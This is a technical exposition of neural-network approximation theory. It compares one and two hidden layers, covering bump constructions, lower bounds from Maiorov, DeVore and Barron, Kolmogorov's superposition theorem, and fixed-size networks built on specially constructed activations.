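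In *Neural networks for localized function approximation*, Mhaskar (1996) explains that "localized" means only a few units should need retraining if the target changes on a small part of its domain. The test case is the indicator function of a square or cube, which is 1 inside and 0 outside. In Mhaskar's account of the theorem, no fixed number of step units in one hidden layer can approximate the indicator of a square to arbitrary accuracy. Lin (2018), in *Generalization and Expressivity for Deep Nets*, uses a stricter definition, under which every cube Q in the input space must have a network h equal to its indicator χ_Q.

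Under the strict definition, step units fail even on a bounded domain. A step unit jumps by the same amount all along its line, so a sum of step units does too. Along the line through one side of the square, the indicator jumps by 1 across the side itself but doesn't jump where the line continues past the corner. The network jumps by the same amount in both places, so if we check its values on either side of the line at each place, at least one of the four must be wrong by 1/4 or more.

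This holds for any number of step units, so widening the layer doesn't help with uniform error. This doesn't contradict the universal approximation theorem, because the indicator is not continuous. The L2 error can be made small with enough units, since a narrow zone around the edges contributes little to it. The 1994 theorem concerns how many units this takes, which must keep growing as the error shrinks.

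Two hidden layers of step units can make a bump with zero error, using a fixed number of units. Chui, Lin and Zhou (2018), in *Construction of neural networks for realization of localized deep learning*, write out the network for a cube with d inputs. It uses 2d + 1 units, laid out like the bumps in the previous section. *Realization of spatial sparseness by deep ReLU nets with massive data* (2019) obtains localized approximation from 4d + 1 ReLU units.

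One hidden layer can do better, and achieve localized approximation, if its size may grow with the required accuracy. In *Extension of localised approximation by neural networks*, Hahm and Hong (1999) require an error of at most 1/n on functions of s variables with a bound on their first derivatives. They also require that a function that is non-zero only on a small region be approximated with a correspondingly small share of the units. About n^s units are enough without this restriction, but with it one hidden layer needs at least a constant times n^s log n. Sigmoid units can meet both requirements with a constant times n^(s+δ) units, for any δ > 0.

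The lower bound comes from applying the alternating sum above inside a bounded cube. Hahm and Hong place copies of a small box at 2^m positions and give them alternating signs, so that each of m given ridges integrates to zero over the whole arrangement. If all the copies fit inside the cube, no sum of m ridges approximates a bump in the original box better, in average absolute error, than the function that is zero everywhere. On a square with sides of length 2, this applies to ten units and any non-negative bump at the centre less than 0.0006 wide. Each additional unit roughly halves that width. The result again holds for any activations, even ones that depend on the target.

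### Chester's pinnacle

In 1990, Chester argued for two hidden layers using a more extreme target, the "pinnacle", which is 1 at the origin and 0 everywhere else. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, report that a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of 1/ε units to reduce the maximum error to about ε, while one with two hidden layers needs only four.

Both counts are easy to reproduce with two inputs and step units that are on at their threshold. The conditions x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 0 all hold only at the origin. Three first-layer units test these conditions and a fourth unit computes their AND, so the network is on at the origin and off everywhere else. This construction takes four units for two inputs and d + 2 units for d inputs.

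With one hidden layer, we can draw N lines through the origin and give each line two step units that face in opposite directions. Both units are on along the line, and exactly one is on everywhere else. Subtracting 1 from each pair's sum gives 1 on its line and 0 off it. The average over the N pairs is 1 at the origin, 1/N on the rest of each line and 0 elsewhere, so 2N units achieve an error of 1/N.

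How well a network approximates the pinnacle depends on how we measure error. The pinnacle is nonzero at only one point, which has probability zero under the uniform distribution, so a network that always outputs 0 has an L2 error of zero.

Chester's explanation applies more widely than the example. *Two Hidden Layers are Usually Better than One*, by Thomas, Petridis and colleagues, quotes Chester's paper as saying that in a single hidden layer "the neurons interact with each other globally". This makes it hard to improve the approximation at one point without making it worse elsewhere. If a network's output is too low in one cell of a 10 by 10 grid, raising a vertical ridge through that cell also raises the nine other cells in its column. Correcting those takes further ridges, which cross still more cells. In the two-layer bump construction, the first layer divides the input space into regions,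 and changing one output weight of the second layer changes the output in essentially one cell.

### Exact classification

When the network only has to answer yes or no, its output can also be a step unit, and one hidden layer is then enough for a single square. Brightwell, Kenyon and Paugam-Moisy (1996), in *Multilayer neural networks*, study which patterns such networks can classify without error, except at points on the boundary lines. The patterns consist of regions cut out by finitely many lines, or by hyperplanes in higher dimensions.

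Lippmann's scheme of ANDs followed by an OR shows that two hidden layers are always enough, but some patterns are impossible with one. In the simplest of these patterns, the two classes swap sides along a line. Suppose the "yes" region consists of two squares, one with its right side on the line x = 0.4 and the other, higher up, with its left side on the same line. As x increases past 0.4, the total entering the output unit must fall below the threshold at the lower square and rise above it at the upper one. This is impossible because the total jumps by the same amount everywhere along the line, so it can't fall in one place and rise in another.

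Another impossible pattern can occur where several lines cross, with two opposite regions marked "yes" and two other opposite regions marked "no". Near the crossing, any hidden unit whose line passes through it is on in exactly one region of each opposite pair, and every other unit has the same output in all four regions. The two "yes" totals therefore have the same sum as the two "no" totals, but the pattern requires the "yes" sum to be more than twice the threshold and the "no" sum to be less. The same conflict can arise among unbounded regions far from all the crossings. Brightwell and colleagues add a fourth pattern, the critical cycle, in which the requirements at several crossings are contradictory only when taken together.

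Adding two pseudo-bumps, as in the previous section, could not isolate two squares in opposite corners of the domain, but that does not prove a second hidden layer is necessary. Brightwell and colleagues cite Gibson's theorem that, for two inputs on a bounded domain, one hidden layer is enough if the classes never swap sides along a line and no three boundary lines meet at a point. Two squares whose sides lie on eight different lines meet both conditions, so some network with one hidden layer classifies them perfectly, though Gibson's proof doesn't construct it.

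Brightwell and colleagues conjectured that in two dimensions, their four patterns are the only obstacles. In higher dimensions, they found it hard even to propose a conjecture.

### Unbounded inputs

One hidden layer can approximate a bump on the whole plane because a bump tends to 0 at infinity. Van Nuland's example of a function that one hidden layer cannot approximate there is a smoothed AND, f(x, y) = h(x)h(y), where h(t) is 0 for t ≤ 0, rises continuously to 1 at t = 1, and stays at 1 for larger t. This function is close to 1 over most of one quadrant and 0 on the other three.

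We can see why by adding the network's outputs at two opposite points, equally far from the origin and a long way out. A sigmoid unit is on at one point and off at the other, so it contributes the same amount to the sum in every direction except along its own edge. The network's sum is therefore the same constant in almost every direction. For the smoothed AND, the sum is 1 if the points lie in the first and third quadrants and 0 if they lie in the second and fourth. A constant must differ from one of these values by at least 1/2, so the network is wrong by at least 1/4 at one of the points.

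No number of sigmoid units in one hidden layer can reduce the error below 1/4. This bound is the best possible, because one hidden layer can approximate h(x)/2 + h(y)/2 − 1/4 as closely as we like. That function differs from the target by (h(x) − 1/2)(h(y) − 1/2), which is never more than 1/4 in size.

Two hidden layers can approximate the smoothed AND to any accuracy on the whole plane, so they can approximate more functions than one layer can. Van Nuland proves that networks with more than two hidden layers can approximate no further functions. One and two layers differ in this way when the activation is bounded and continuous and has different limits at −∞ and +∞, as the sigmoid does. If the two limits are equal, as for a Gaussian, one hidden layer can approximate everything that deeper networks can.

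On a bounded square, the smoothed AND is just another continuous function, and one hidden layer can approximate it too. The claims about one hidden layer differ in the domain they cover and in whether they require an exact match:

| Claim about one hidden layer, with two inputs | Domain | Exact or approximate |
|---|---|---|
| No finite sum of units equals a bump | Whole plane | Exact |
| Enough sigmoid or ReLU units come within any ε of a continuous bump | Whole plane or bounded set | Approximate |
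| No fixed number of step units approximates a square's indicator to every accuracy | Bounded set | Approximate, with limited size |
| Step units cannot classify certain patterns without error | Whole plane, and for some patterns bounded sets | Exact |
| No sigmoid network comes closer than 1/4 to the smoothed AND | Whole plane | Approximate |
| Enough sigmoid units come within any ε of the smoothed AND | Bounded set | Approximate |

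## How many units does the bump construction need?

A grid with N cells per side divides the m-dimensional cube into N^m boxes. Lapedes and Farber give each box its own bump, with 2m new units in the first hidden layer and one in the second, so the network has (2m + 1)N^m hidden units. For example, a 10 by 10 grid needs 500 hidden units.

Most of these first-layer units are copies of one another. The unit that switches on at x = 0.3 does so along a line across the whole square, so it can serve as the left edge of the ten cells to its right and the right edge of the ten cells to its left. A grid has only N + 1 edges for each input. With shared edges, the first layer needs m(N + 1) units, while the second still needs N^m, one for each height. The 10 by 10 grid then takes 22 + 100 = 122 units, and its output is unchanged.

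The outermost edges are also unnecessary, and they cause a small error. At x = 0 the first edge unit reaches only half its full value, so the bumps along that side have half their height there, and no neighbouring bump outside the square makes up the difference. Replacing the edge at 0 with a constant and dropping the edge at 1 corrects this and reduces the total to 118 units.

Sharing makes the first layer almost negligible, but the second layer still needs N^m units. How large N must be depends on the target function f. Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L and each bump has the height of f at the centre of its cell. The corners of a cell are farthest from its centre, at a distance of √m/(2N), so with perfect bumps the error is at most L√m/(2N). To guarantee an error of at most ε, we therefore need N = L√m/(2ε), rounded up. The last two columns of the table use L = 1 and ε = 0.05.

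| Inputs m | Separate bumps, N = 10 | Shared edges, N = 10 | N for error 0.05 | Units for error 0.05, shared edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 122 | 15 | 257 |
| 3 | 7,000 | 1,033 | 18 | 5,889 |
| 10 | 2.1 × 10^11 | 1.0 × 10^10 | 32 | 1.1 × 10^15 |

With ten inputs, halving the error multiplies the number of bumps by 2^10, or 1,024, which is an example of the curse of dimensionality. The factor √m makes this slightly worse, because the corners of a box move away from its centre as the dimension grows.

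### Connections and weights

On the 10 by 10 grid, sharing edges cuts the number of units by a factor of four but the number of weights and biases by only about two. A separate bump uses 6m + 2 weights and biases, or 1,400 for the whole grid. With shared edges, each second-layer unit still needs connections to two edges per input, so the total is 2m(N + 1) + (2m + 2)N^m, or 644. In three dimensions, the total falls from 20,000 to 8,066. Only N^m of these weights, the heights, depend on the target.

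The weights stay moderate, and only the number of units grows exponentially. A ridge one cell wide peaks at tanh(w/(4N)), so the first-layer weight w must grow in proportion to N. It must also grow with m to keep the dips at the corners to a small part of the cube, because with more inputs a random point is more likely to be near two walls at once. For ten inputs and N = 32, keeping that part to 1 percent requires a weight of roughly 20,000. A gain of 25 in the second layer keeps the leakage between bumps near 0.001 if the heights are at most 1, and the output weights are the heights.

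### Estimates for two sigmoid layers

The table assumes perfect bumps, but sigmoid bumps have dips at the corners, so bounding the uniform error takes more units. *Kolmogorov's Theorem and Multilayer Neural Networks* (Kůrková, 1992) gives an explicit unit count for any continuous function f and any sigmoid. The proof uses K shifted grids, much like the averaging repair described earlier. The network has mK(K + 1) units in the first layer and K²(K + 1)^m in the second, where K depends on the accuracy, the size of f and how fast f changes.

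For f(x, y) = xy and an error of 0.1, Kůrková's conditions first hold at K = 60, where the formulas give 7,320 units in the first layer and 13.4 million in the second. Averaging 20 shifted grids of at most 21 by 21 cells gives about the same guarantee with fewer than 9,000 second-layer units, so the estimate is far from tight for this function. The advantage of Kůrková's construction is that one set of hidden-layer weights and biases works for all functions with the same bounds on size and variation. Only the output weights have to be fitted, which is a linear regression.

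Ito (1994), in *Approximation Capability of Layered Neural Networks with Sigmoid Units on Two Layers*, also estimated the number of units needed in each layer from the target and the required accuracy. Ito's estimates improve on Kůrková's for step units in both uniform error and L^p error (the L2 error and its relatives), but for other sigmoids only in L^p error. Step units may be easier because they avoid the corner dips. A step unit is either on or off at its threshold, so every point belongs to exactly one cell, and the plain grid needs no repair.

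### Can another method avoid the exponential?

DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in *Optimal Nonlinear Approximation* (1989) that the exponential growth is unavoidable for a broad class of methods. These methods describe the target by P numbers and can use any rule to turn the numbers into an approximation, but the numbers must vary continuously with the target.

The argument is short for functions with Lipschitz constant L. We divide the cube into N^m cells, with N^m greater than P, and place a cone of height L/(2N) and slope L in the middle of each. We then multiply each cone by a factor between −1 and 1, with at least one factor equal to 1 or −1. The possible factors form the surface of a cube in more than P dimensions. By Borsuk's antipodal theorem, a continuous map from this surface to P numbers takes the same value at two opposite points. The method therefore assigns the same numbers,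 and the same approximation, to some sum of scaled cones g and its negative −g. At the tip of a full-height cone, g and −g differ by L/N, so the approximation is wrong by at least L/(2N) for one of them.

A grid of bumps describes the target function by N^m heights and guarantees an error of at most L√m/(2N). The heights vary continuously with the target. Any other method that describes the target by continuously varying numbers, but uses fewer than N^m of them, can improve on this guarantee by at most a factor of √m. For ten inputs and L = 1, a continuous method needs at least 10^10 numbers to guarantee an error below 0.05.

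Smoother targets are easier to approximate. If all derivatives of f up to order r are bounded, the cones have to be replaced by smooth bumps with height proportional to N^(−r), and the lower bound on the error becomes a constant times P^(−r/m). Reaching error ε therefore takes a number of parameters that grows at least like ε^(−m/r). This rate depends only on the ratio m/r, so it is the same for ten inputs and ten bounded derivatives as for one input and one bounded derivative.

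The theorem applies to the number of parameters, and two hidden layers of W units each have about W² weights between them. This means 10^10 parameters could fit into two layers of 100,000 units, so the theorem doesn't rule out that a second layer halves the exponent in the number of units. The bump construction doesn't use this possibility, because its weights between the layers are the same for every target function.

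Hutter defends the continuity condition by arguing that gradient descent, which moves the weights in small steps, is unlikely to find a small improvement in the function if it requires a jump to distant weights. But the condition restricts the method, not the network. DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2021), in *Neural network approximation*, describe how ReLU networks can beat the rates of stable methods by sacrificing numerical stability. Mhaskar and Micchelli, in *How to Choose an Activation Function*, cite the 1989 theorem for the claim that functions with a bounded gradient need on the order of ε^(−m) units whatever the activation. That claim is too strong without the continuity condition, even for one hidden layer.

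### What one hidden layer can achieve

Maiorov found the best rate for one hidden layer without any continuity condition. For some function with r bounded derivatives, every sum of n ridge functions has an error of at least a constant times n^(−r/(m−1)). This bound holds for any directions and profiles, and therefore for any activation.

The exponent is m − 1 instead of m because the profile of a ridge can be any function of one variable. At a resolution of s steps per unit of length, describing a profile takes about s numbers, so describing n ridges takes about ns. An arbitrary function of m variables takes about s^m numbers at the same resolution, so n must be about s^(m−1). The proof makes this precise by counting sign patterns. It places a small bump, pointing up or down, in each cell of a grid with on the order of s^m cells. If n is too small, ridge sums can produce only a tiny fraction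 of the possible patterns, so for some pattern every ridge sum has the wrong sign in a fixed share of the cells.

Maiorov first proved the bound for L2 error, and *On the best approximation by ridge functions in the uniform norm* (2002) extended it to uniform error. Maiorov (2010), in *Best Approximation by Ridge Functions in Lp-Spaces*, added the weaker measures, including average absolute error. Geuchen, Salanevich and colleagues (2024), in *On Best Approximation by Multivariate Ridge Functions*, found and repaired a gap in the 2010 proof. *On the Approximation of Functional Classes Equipped with a Uniform Measure* (1999) shows that the same rate applies to a set of functions with probability as close to 1 as we like, so the bound does not depend on a few unusual functions.

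Networks can reach this rate, but only with an artificial activation. Hutter describes a smooth, increasing sigmoid whose graph contains a close copy of every polynomial from an infinite list, each at a different place along the axis. Shifting a unit's bias selects one of these copies, and a small change in the target can require an enormous shift.

For ordinary activations, Mhaskar proved in 1996 that one hidden layer achieves an error of order n^(−r/m), which matches the lower bound for continuous methods. His result covers the standard sigmoid and any other activation that is infinitely differentiable on some interval and not a polynomial there. An earlier bound by Mhaskar and Micchelli for the sigmoid had an extra squared logarithmic factor.

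The proof first approximates the function by a polynomial of degree k. If the function has r bounded derivatives, the error can be kept within a constant times k^(−r). Every polynomial of degree k in m variables is a sum of about k^(m−1) ridges whose profiles are polynomials in one variable. Each profile takes k + 1 units, so the total is about k^m.

The units form a power of t by taking differences. For the square, with a small step h and a point θ where the second derivative σ″ is not zero,

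t² ≈ [σ(θ + ht) + σ(θ − ht) − 2σ(θ)] / (h²σ″(θ)).

This gives a very small network for f(x, y) = xy, which equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. The constant terms cancel, leaving four sigmoid units in one hidden layer. With θ = −1.317 and h = 0.173, the output weights are about ±87 and the error is at most 0.01 on the unit square. The grid of bumps used 122 units for an error of 0.095, not counting the dips.

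The example favors the polynomial method because xy is itself a polynomial of degree two. But flat-topped bumps are at a general disadvantage for smooth targets. The function f(x) = x₁ has derivatives of every order, yet a grid of flat bumps still has an error of 1/(2N). Lapedes and Farber saw a similar inefficiency in "exclusive or", which takes ten hidden units with two bumps but far fewer with a single ridge. They wrote that two hidden layers are sufficient but "may not be efficient".

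The next table gives the factor by which the number of units grows when the error halves, for the worst function of ten inputs with r bounded derivatives.

| Bounded derivatives r | Two layers, flat bumps | One layer of sigmoids | Lower limit for any one-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 512 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 32 | 23 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 | 1.9 |

For the worst function of a given smoothness r, the bump construction with two hidden layers has no better exponent than a network with one, and its exponent is worse when r is 2 or more. So the construction doesn't prove that depth saves units. Proving that would require particular functions that a small network with two hidden layers can compute but no small network with one hidden layer can approximate.

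### What the second layer adds

The second layer does make the network easier to change locally. Chui, Li and Mhaskar (1996), in *Limitations of the approximation capabilities of neural networks with one hidden layer*, use "spline-like localization" for the requirement that a target confined to a small region should use only a small share of the units. Hahm and Hong write out the condition. If a method uses t units to approximate every function in the class to within 1/n, a function that is non-zero only on a set of diameter δ may use at most (δ^m + n^(−m))t of them. The second term keeps this limit from approaching zero as the region shrinks.

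This condition raises the count for one hidden layer from order n^m to at least order n^m log n. The logarithm comes from the smallest bumps. The condition allows a bump of width about 1/n only a constant times t/n^m units, but one hidden layer needs about log n units to approximate it.

With two hidden layers of step units, however, a bump takes 2m + 1 units no matter how narrow it is. Mhaskar had already built localized networks of the optimal order in 1993, using several hidden layers and activations that grow like a power of their input.

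This advantage is real but small. At n = 1,000, the base-2 logarithm of n is about 10, whereas n^m for ten inputs is 10^30. One hidden layer can meet the condition with on the order of n^(m+γ) units for any γ > 0, so the factor separating one hidden layer from two in the 1996 theorem grows more slowly than any power of n. This separation applies only to networks that have to be localized.

The size of the output weights is a stronger practical argument. In the four-unit network for xy, reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the weights from 87 to about 8,700. Approximating a power t^k takes differences of order k, and the weights grow like h^(−k). For k = 10 and h = 0.1, that is a factor of 10^10. The network then has to subtract huge, nearly equal numbers. Single-precision arithmetic keeps only about seven digits, so the rounding errors alone could reach the hundreds.

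Part of this growth is unavoidable. Mhaskar reports a proof that when the activation is smoother than the target, the coefficients must become unbounded as the required accuracy increases, although the weights and biases inside the units can stay bounded. In the bump construction, the output weights never exceed the largest value of |f|, but the first-layer weights grow in proportion to N. Neither result shows that one hidden layer needs weights as large as h^(−k), so the comparison is between two known constructions rather than the best networks of each kind.

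### Barron's way round the exponential

All the exponential lower bounds so far concern the worst function in a very large class. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, chose a smaller class, in which one hidden layer avoids the exponential rate. Write f as a mixture of waves,

f(x) = ∫ e^(iω·x) f̂(ω) dω,

where the vector ω gives the direction and frequency of each wave and f̂(ω) its strength. Then define

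C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω.

The constant C_f is the total strength of the waves that make up f, each weighted by its frequency, so it is large for functions that oscillate quickly. Barron proved that if C_f is finite, then for every n, some network with one hidden layer of n sigmoid units has a squared L2 error of at most (2ρC_f)²/n on a ball of radius ρ, under any input distribution. The exponent of n does not depend on the number of inputs.

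The proof uses random sampling. Each wave is a ridge function, which is a mixture of steps in the same direction. So, up to a constant, the whole function is an average over infinitely many signed step units, with a total weight of at most 2ρC_f. If we draw n of these units at random and average them, the expected squared error falls like 1/n, just as the margin of error in an opinion poll depends on the number of people asked and not on the size of the country. At least one draw must have a squared error no larger than the expected value.

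One example is the Gaussian f(x) = exp(−|x − c|²/2), where c is the centre of the cube [0, 1]^m. The strengths of its waves follow a standard normal distribution, so C_f is at most √m. The cube fits in a ball of radius √m/2, so Barron's bound becomes m²/n. With ten inputs, a network needs at most a million units to reach an L2 error of 0.0001 (a typical error of 0.01). A grid of flat bumps needs about 17 cells per side, or about 2 × 10^12 bumps, to reach the same error.

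Most of the difference comes from fitting the inner weights to the target. Barron also proved that if we fix n functions in advance and adjust only the coefficients of their sum, the worst L2 error in this class is at least of order n^(−2/m). This bound applies to the grid of bumps, because only their heights are adjustable. For ten inputs, the worst error therefore falls no faster than n^(−0.2), compared with 1/n when the inner weights are fitted too. Barron noted that for m > 1, no one-layer sigmoid network can achieve a better rate than n^(−(1+2/m)) over the whole class, so 1/n is nearly the best possible rate when m is large. Siegel and Xu (2024) later proved sharp lower bounds for closely related classes, for both sigmoid and ReLU-type activations, in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-Widths*.

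Barron's theorem bounds only the L2 error, and it doesn't provide a fast way to find the weights. A lemma by Jones allows the units to be added one at a time, but Barron knew of no algorithm that provably does this in time polynomial in the number of inputs.

The constant C_f is finite if f has enough square-integrable derivatives (for ten inputs, up to order seven is enough), but it can still grow exponentially with m, and then so does the bound on n. Barron lists many functions for which C_f grows only like √m or m, and shows how to bound it when we shift, scale, add or compose such functions. For all of these, one hidden layer needs only polynomially many units to reach a given L2 error. A second hidden layer can therefore save exponentially many units, at a fixed L2 error, only on functions whose C_f grows exponentially with m.

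## Can a fixed number of units in two hidden layers approximate every function?

Yes, a network with two hidden layers and a fixed number of units can approximate every continuous function on the cube to any accuracy if it uses a specially built sigmoid. The number of units depends only on the number of inputs, d. The proof uses a theorem from 1957 that breaks a function of many variables into functions of one variable. A fixed number of units isn't enough with the standard sigmoid or the ReLU, and when d is 2 or more, it isn't enough in one hidden layer with any activation function.

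### Kolmogorov's superposition theorem

In 1900 David Hilbert conjectured that the roots of a certain equation of degree seven, as functions of its three coefficients, cannot be composed from functions of two variables. Arnold disproved this in 1957. In the same year Kolmogorov proved that functions of one variable and addition are enough to build every continuous function.

In the form that Lorentz and Sprecher later gave it, the theorem applies to any d ≥ 2. There are positive constants λ₁, …, λ_d with a sum of at most 1, and 2d + 1 continuous, strictly increasing functions φ₁, …, φ_(2d+1) from [0, 1] to itself. With these, every continuous function f on the cube [0, 1]^d equals

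f(x₁, …, x_d) = Σₚ g( λ₁φₚ(x₁) + … + λ_dφₚ(x_d) ), with p from 1 to 2d + 1,

for some continuous function g of one variable. The constants and the inner functions φₚ are the same for every f, and only the outer function g depends on it. For two inputs, the formula has five terms.

If the functions did not have to be continuous, one term would be enough. Schmidt-Hieber (2021), in *The Kolmogorov–Arnold representation theorem revisited*, shows this by interleaving digits. The inputs 0.37 and 0.52 become 0.3572, which is the sum of 0.3070 (a function of the first input) and 0.0502 (a function of the second). This sum determines both inputs, so g can map it to the value of f at those inputs. But the inner function is discontinuous. As the first input rises through 0.4, its digits change from 0.3999… to 0.4, and its contribution to the sum jumps from about 0.309 to 0.4.

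Kůrková's proof of an approximate version explains why continuous inner functions lead to 2d + 1 terms. Each term has its own grid of boxes with thin gaps between them. The inner sum is nearly constant on each box and differs from box to box, so g can give every box its own height. In the gaps, the inner sum changes continuously from one value to the next, and the term may be wrong. Shifting the grids, as in the averaging repair for bumps, ensures that each coordinate of a point lies in a gap of at most one grid, so at least K − d of K terms are right at any point.

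If each right term contributes f/(K − d), then K − d of them add up to about f. The other d terms add an error of at most about d/(K − d) times the largest value of |f|. The fraction d/(K − d) is below 1 exactly when K is at least 2d + 1. When it is, we can treat the error as a new target and repeat the procedure on finer grids. With two inputs and five grids, each round leaves about two thirds of the previous error, so about a dozen rounds reduce it to 1 percent.

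### From the theorem to a network

Hecht-Nielsen pointed out in 1987 that Kolmogorov's formula has the structure of a network with two hidden layers. The first layer computes the d(2d + 1) values φₚ(x_q), the second applies g to 2d + 1 weighted sums of them, and the output adds the results. Unlike an ordinary network, which has a fixed activation and adjusts its weights to the target, the formula uses the same weights for every target and changes the second layer's activation g.

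The one-variable functions are also very rough. Kůrková describes their graphs as fractal, and Schmidt-Hieber notes that g can vary wildly even when f is smooth. In 1989, Girosi and Poggio declared the theorem irrelevant to neural networks, and Hornik, Stinchcombe and White wrote that it "does not and cannot explain the successes achieved in applications".

Kůrková (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, answered that the roughness matters less if we only want to approximate f. Staircases built from any sigmoid can approximate the φₚ and g as closely as we like, and replacing the φₚ and g with these staircases gives a network with two hidden layers of ordinary sigmoid units.

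Kůrková's 1992 paper builds the staircases directly, using K²(K + 1)^d units in the second layer, as estimated in the previous section. The number of grids K must exceed d(1 + M/ε), where M is the largest value of |f|, so the network still grows as the error ε shrinks. For a Lipschitz target and small errors, halving ε roughly doubles K, which multiplies the number of second-layer units by about 2^(d+2), or 4,096 for ten inputs. Schmidt-Hieber calls the construction suboptimal because it uses more than K^(d+4) weights where about K^d parameters should be enough.

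### One activation for every target

Maiorov and Pinkus showed in 1999 that a fixed number of units is enough. They built a single activation that contains a close copy of every function g that could appear in Kolmogorov's formula. As Yarotsky (2021) states their theorem in *Elementary superexpressive activations*, the activation is smooth, strictly increasing and sigmoidal, and a network with 3d units in the first hidden layer and 6d + 3 in the second can approximate every continuous function of d inputs to any uniform accuracy. Only the weights and biases depend on the target function and the accuracy.

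Like the artificial sigmoid in the previous section, the activation stores copies of an infinite list of polynomials u₁, u₂, u₃, and so on. One list is enough because polynomials with rational coefficients fit into a single list and approximate every continuous function on [0, 1]. Guliyev and Ismailov (2021), in *Approximation Capability of Two Hidden Layer Feedforward Neural Networks with Fixed Weights*, give an explicit formula and a program to compute it. For inputs between 0 and 1,

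σ(z) = aₙ + bₙuₙ(z − 2n + 1) for z between 2n − 1 and 2n.

The numbers aₙ and bₙ compress each copy into a narrow band just below 1, and smooth joins connect the copies. The bands approach 1 as n grows, so σ is still a sigmoid. A unit with weight 1 and bias 2n − 1 computes aₙ + bₙuₙ(x), and the output layer undoes the compression. The list contains only polynomials with leading coefficient 1 because the output weight can supply any other leading coefficient.

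The list begins 1, x², x, x² − x. The copy of x² therefore lies between z = 3 and z = 4. In one version of the activation, σ(z) is about 0.936 + 0.032(z − 3)² there, which gives

x² = 31.3σ(x + 3) − 29.3.

This is exact on the whole interval, apart from rounding in these numbers. One unit and an output bias replace the 19-unit staircase that approximated x² to within 0.05.

With more inputs, the network follows Kolmogorov's formula. The second-layer units all use the copy of a polynomial close to g. The first-layer units use copies of polynomials close to the φₚ. These polynomials must be accurate enough that their errors hardly change the second layer's output.

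### Why published counts differ

Guliyev and Ismailov use d units in the first layer and 2d + 2 in the second, for a total of 3d + 2. Ismailov reached the same numbers in 2014, but without a computable activation. These counts are smaller than those of Maiorov and Pinkus, partly because the activation is only nearly increasing. Hutter explains that a strictly increasing activation has to store slanted versions of the polynomials, so extra units are needed to remove the slant.

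In Guliyev and Ismailov's formula, the first-layer biases change from one second-layer unit to the next, so each second-layer unit has its own d first-layer units. If all second-layer units share one first layer, as in an ordinary network, that layer needs d(2d + 1) units instead of d. Maiorov and Pinkus also count the first layer separately for each second-layer unit.

An output bias could replace one of Guliyev and Ismailov's 2d + 2 second-layer units, which only supplies a constant. The proof in *Surprising Properties of Two-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* doesn't need this constant because it stores the polynomials uncompressed in an activation function that is not a sigmoid.

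| Construction | Activation | Published count, first and second layer | Units for two inputs with a shared first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maiorov and Pinkus | Strictly increasing sigmoid | 3d and 6d + 3 | At most 90 + 15 |
| Hutter | Increasing | (4d + 3)(2d + 1) and 4d + 3 | 55 + 11 |
| Guliyev and Ismailov | Nearly increasing sigmoid | d and 2d + 2 | 10 + 6 |
| *Surprising Properties* | Not a sigmoid | d and 2d + 1 | 10 + 5 |

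For ten inputs, Guliyev and Ismailov's network has 232 units by the stricter count, regardless of the accuracy required. The grid of bumps needed about 10^15 units for an error of 0.05.

### One hidden layer

With one input, a single hidden layer of fixed size is enough. *On the Approximation by Single Hidden Layer Feedforward Neural Networks* (Guliyev and Ismailov, 2017) uses two units, both with weight 1, and the second again supplies only a constant. *A single hidden layer feedforward network with only one neuron* (Guliyev and Ismailov, 2016) uses one unit.

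With two or more inputs, no fixed number of units in a single hidden layer is enough. Lin and Pinkus proved in 1993 that for every k, some continuous function on a bounded set cannot be approximated arbitrarily well by sums of k ridge functions. This holds even if we choose the directions and profiles to suit the target, so no choice of activation function removes the limit. Maiorov's lower bound in the previous section gives the corresponding rate.

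Guliyev and Ismailov (2017) also conclude that a network with one hidden layer cannot approximate every continuous function if its weights point in only k different directions, even with unlimited units. For example, if every unit in a network with two inputs depends on x alone or on y alone, the alternating sum of the network's values at the four corners of the unit square is zero, as with the two crossed ridges earlier. For the function xy this sum is 1, so the network's approximation of xy is wrong by at least 1/4 at some corner. Guliyev and Ismailov's network with two hidden layers uses only these two directions in its first layer, yet it can approximate every continuous function.

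### The cost in precision

A fixed-size network has to store everything about the target in a few parameters. Guliyev and Ismailov calculated some of these parameters for networks with one input. On the interval from −1 to 1, their two-unit network represents x³ + x² − 5x + 3 exactly, with biases of 467 and 3. For sin x − x cos(x + 1), even an error of 0.95 requires a bias of about 10^53. An error of 0.01 requires a bias with more than five million digits, which takes about 2.3 megabytes to store.

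The parameters also jump when the target function changes slightly. In the list above, x² is second, so its bias is 3. The only copy of x² + x/1000 is so far along the list that its bias has about 3 × 10^300 digits. The stretches in between hold unrelated polynomials. The continuity condition in the previous section excludes methods of this kind.

No choice of activation avoids the need for precision. Suppose a network must approximate every function of ten inputs with Lipschitz constant 1 to within 0.05. On a grid of 9^10 cells, the cones from the previous section, each pointing up or down, form 2^(9^10) such functions, and any two of them differ by at least 1/9 somewhere. This is more than twice the allowed error, so one setting of the parameters can't approximate two of these functions. The parameters must therefore contain at least 9^10 bits in total, or about 3.5 billion, which takes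 more than 100 million 32-bit parameters.

### Unlimited capacity to fit data

The VC dimension of a set of classifiers is the largest number of points to which they can assign yes-or-no labels in every possible way. *Surprising Properties* shows that the fixed-size networks have infinite VC dimension. For any finite set of distinct points labeled 1 or −1, some continuous function equals the label at each point. A network within 1/2 of that function has the correct sign at every point.

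The network can therefore fit a million randomly labelled examples as perfectly as correctly labelled ones, without adding a unit. Standard guarantees that a good fit to the training examples will carry over to new inputs don't apply here, because they require a finite VC dimension, which this network doesn't have. Having few parameters doesn't provide such a guarantee either. The sign of sin(θx) has only one parameter, θ, but it can produce every labelling of suitably chosen points on a line.

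### Simpler activations

Fixed-size networks can also approximate every continuous function with activations that don't contain a list of polynomials. Yarotsky proved this for networks in which some units apply the sine and others its inverse, the arcsine. Standard sigmoid units also work when combined with units that round down to a whole number. Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *Deep Network Approximation*, use a single activation made from a triangular wave and an S-shaped curve, in networks of width 36d(2d + 1) with 11 hidden layers.

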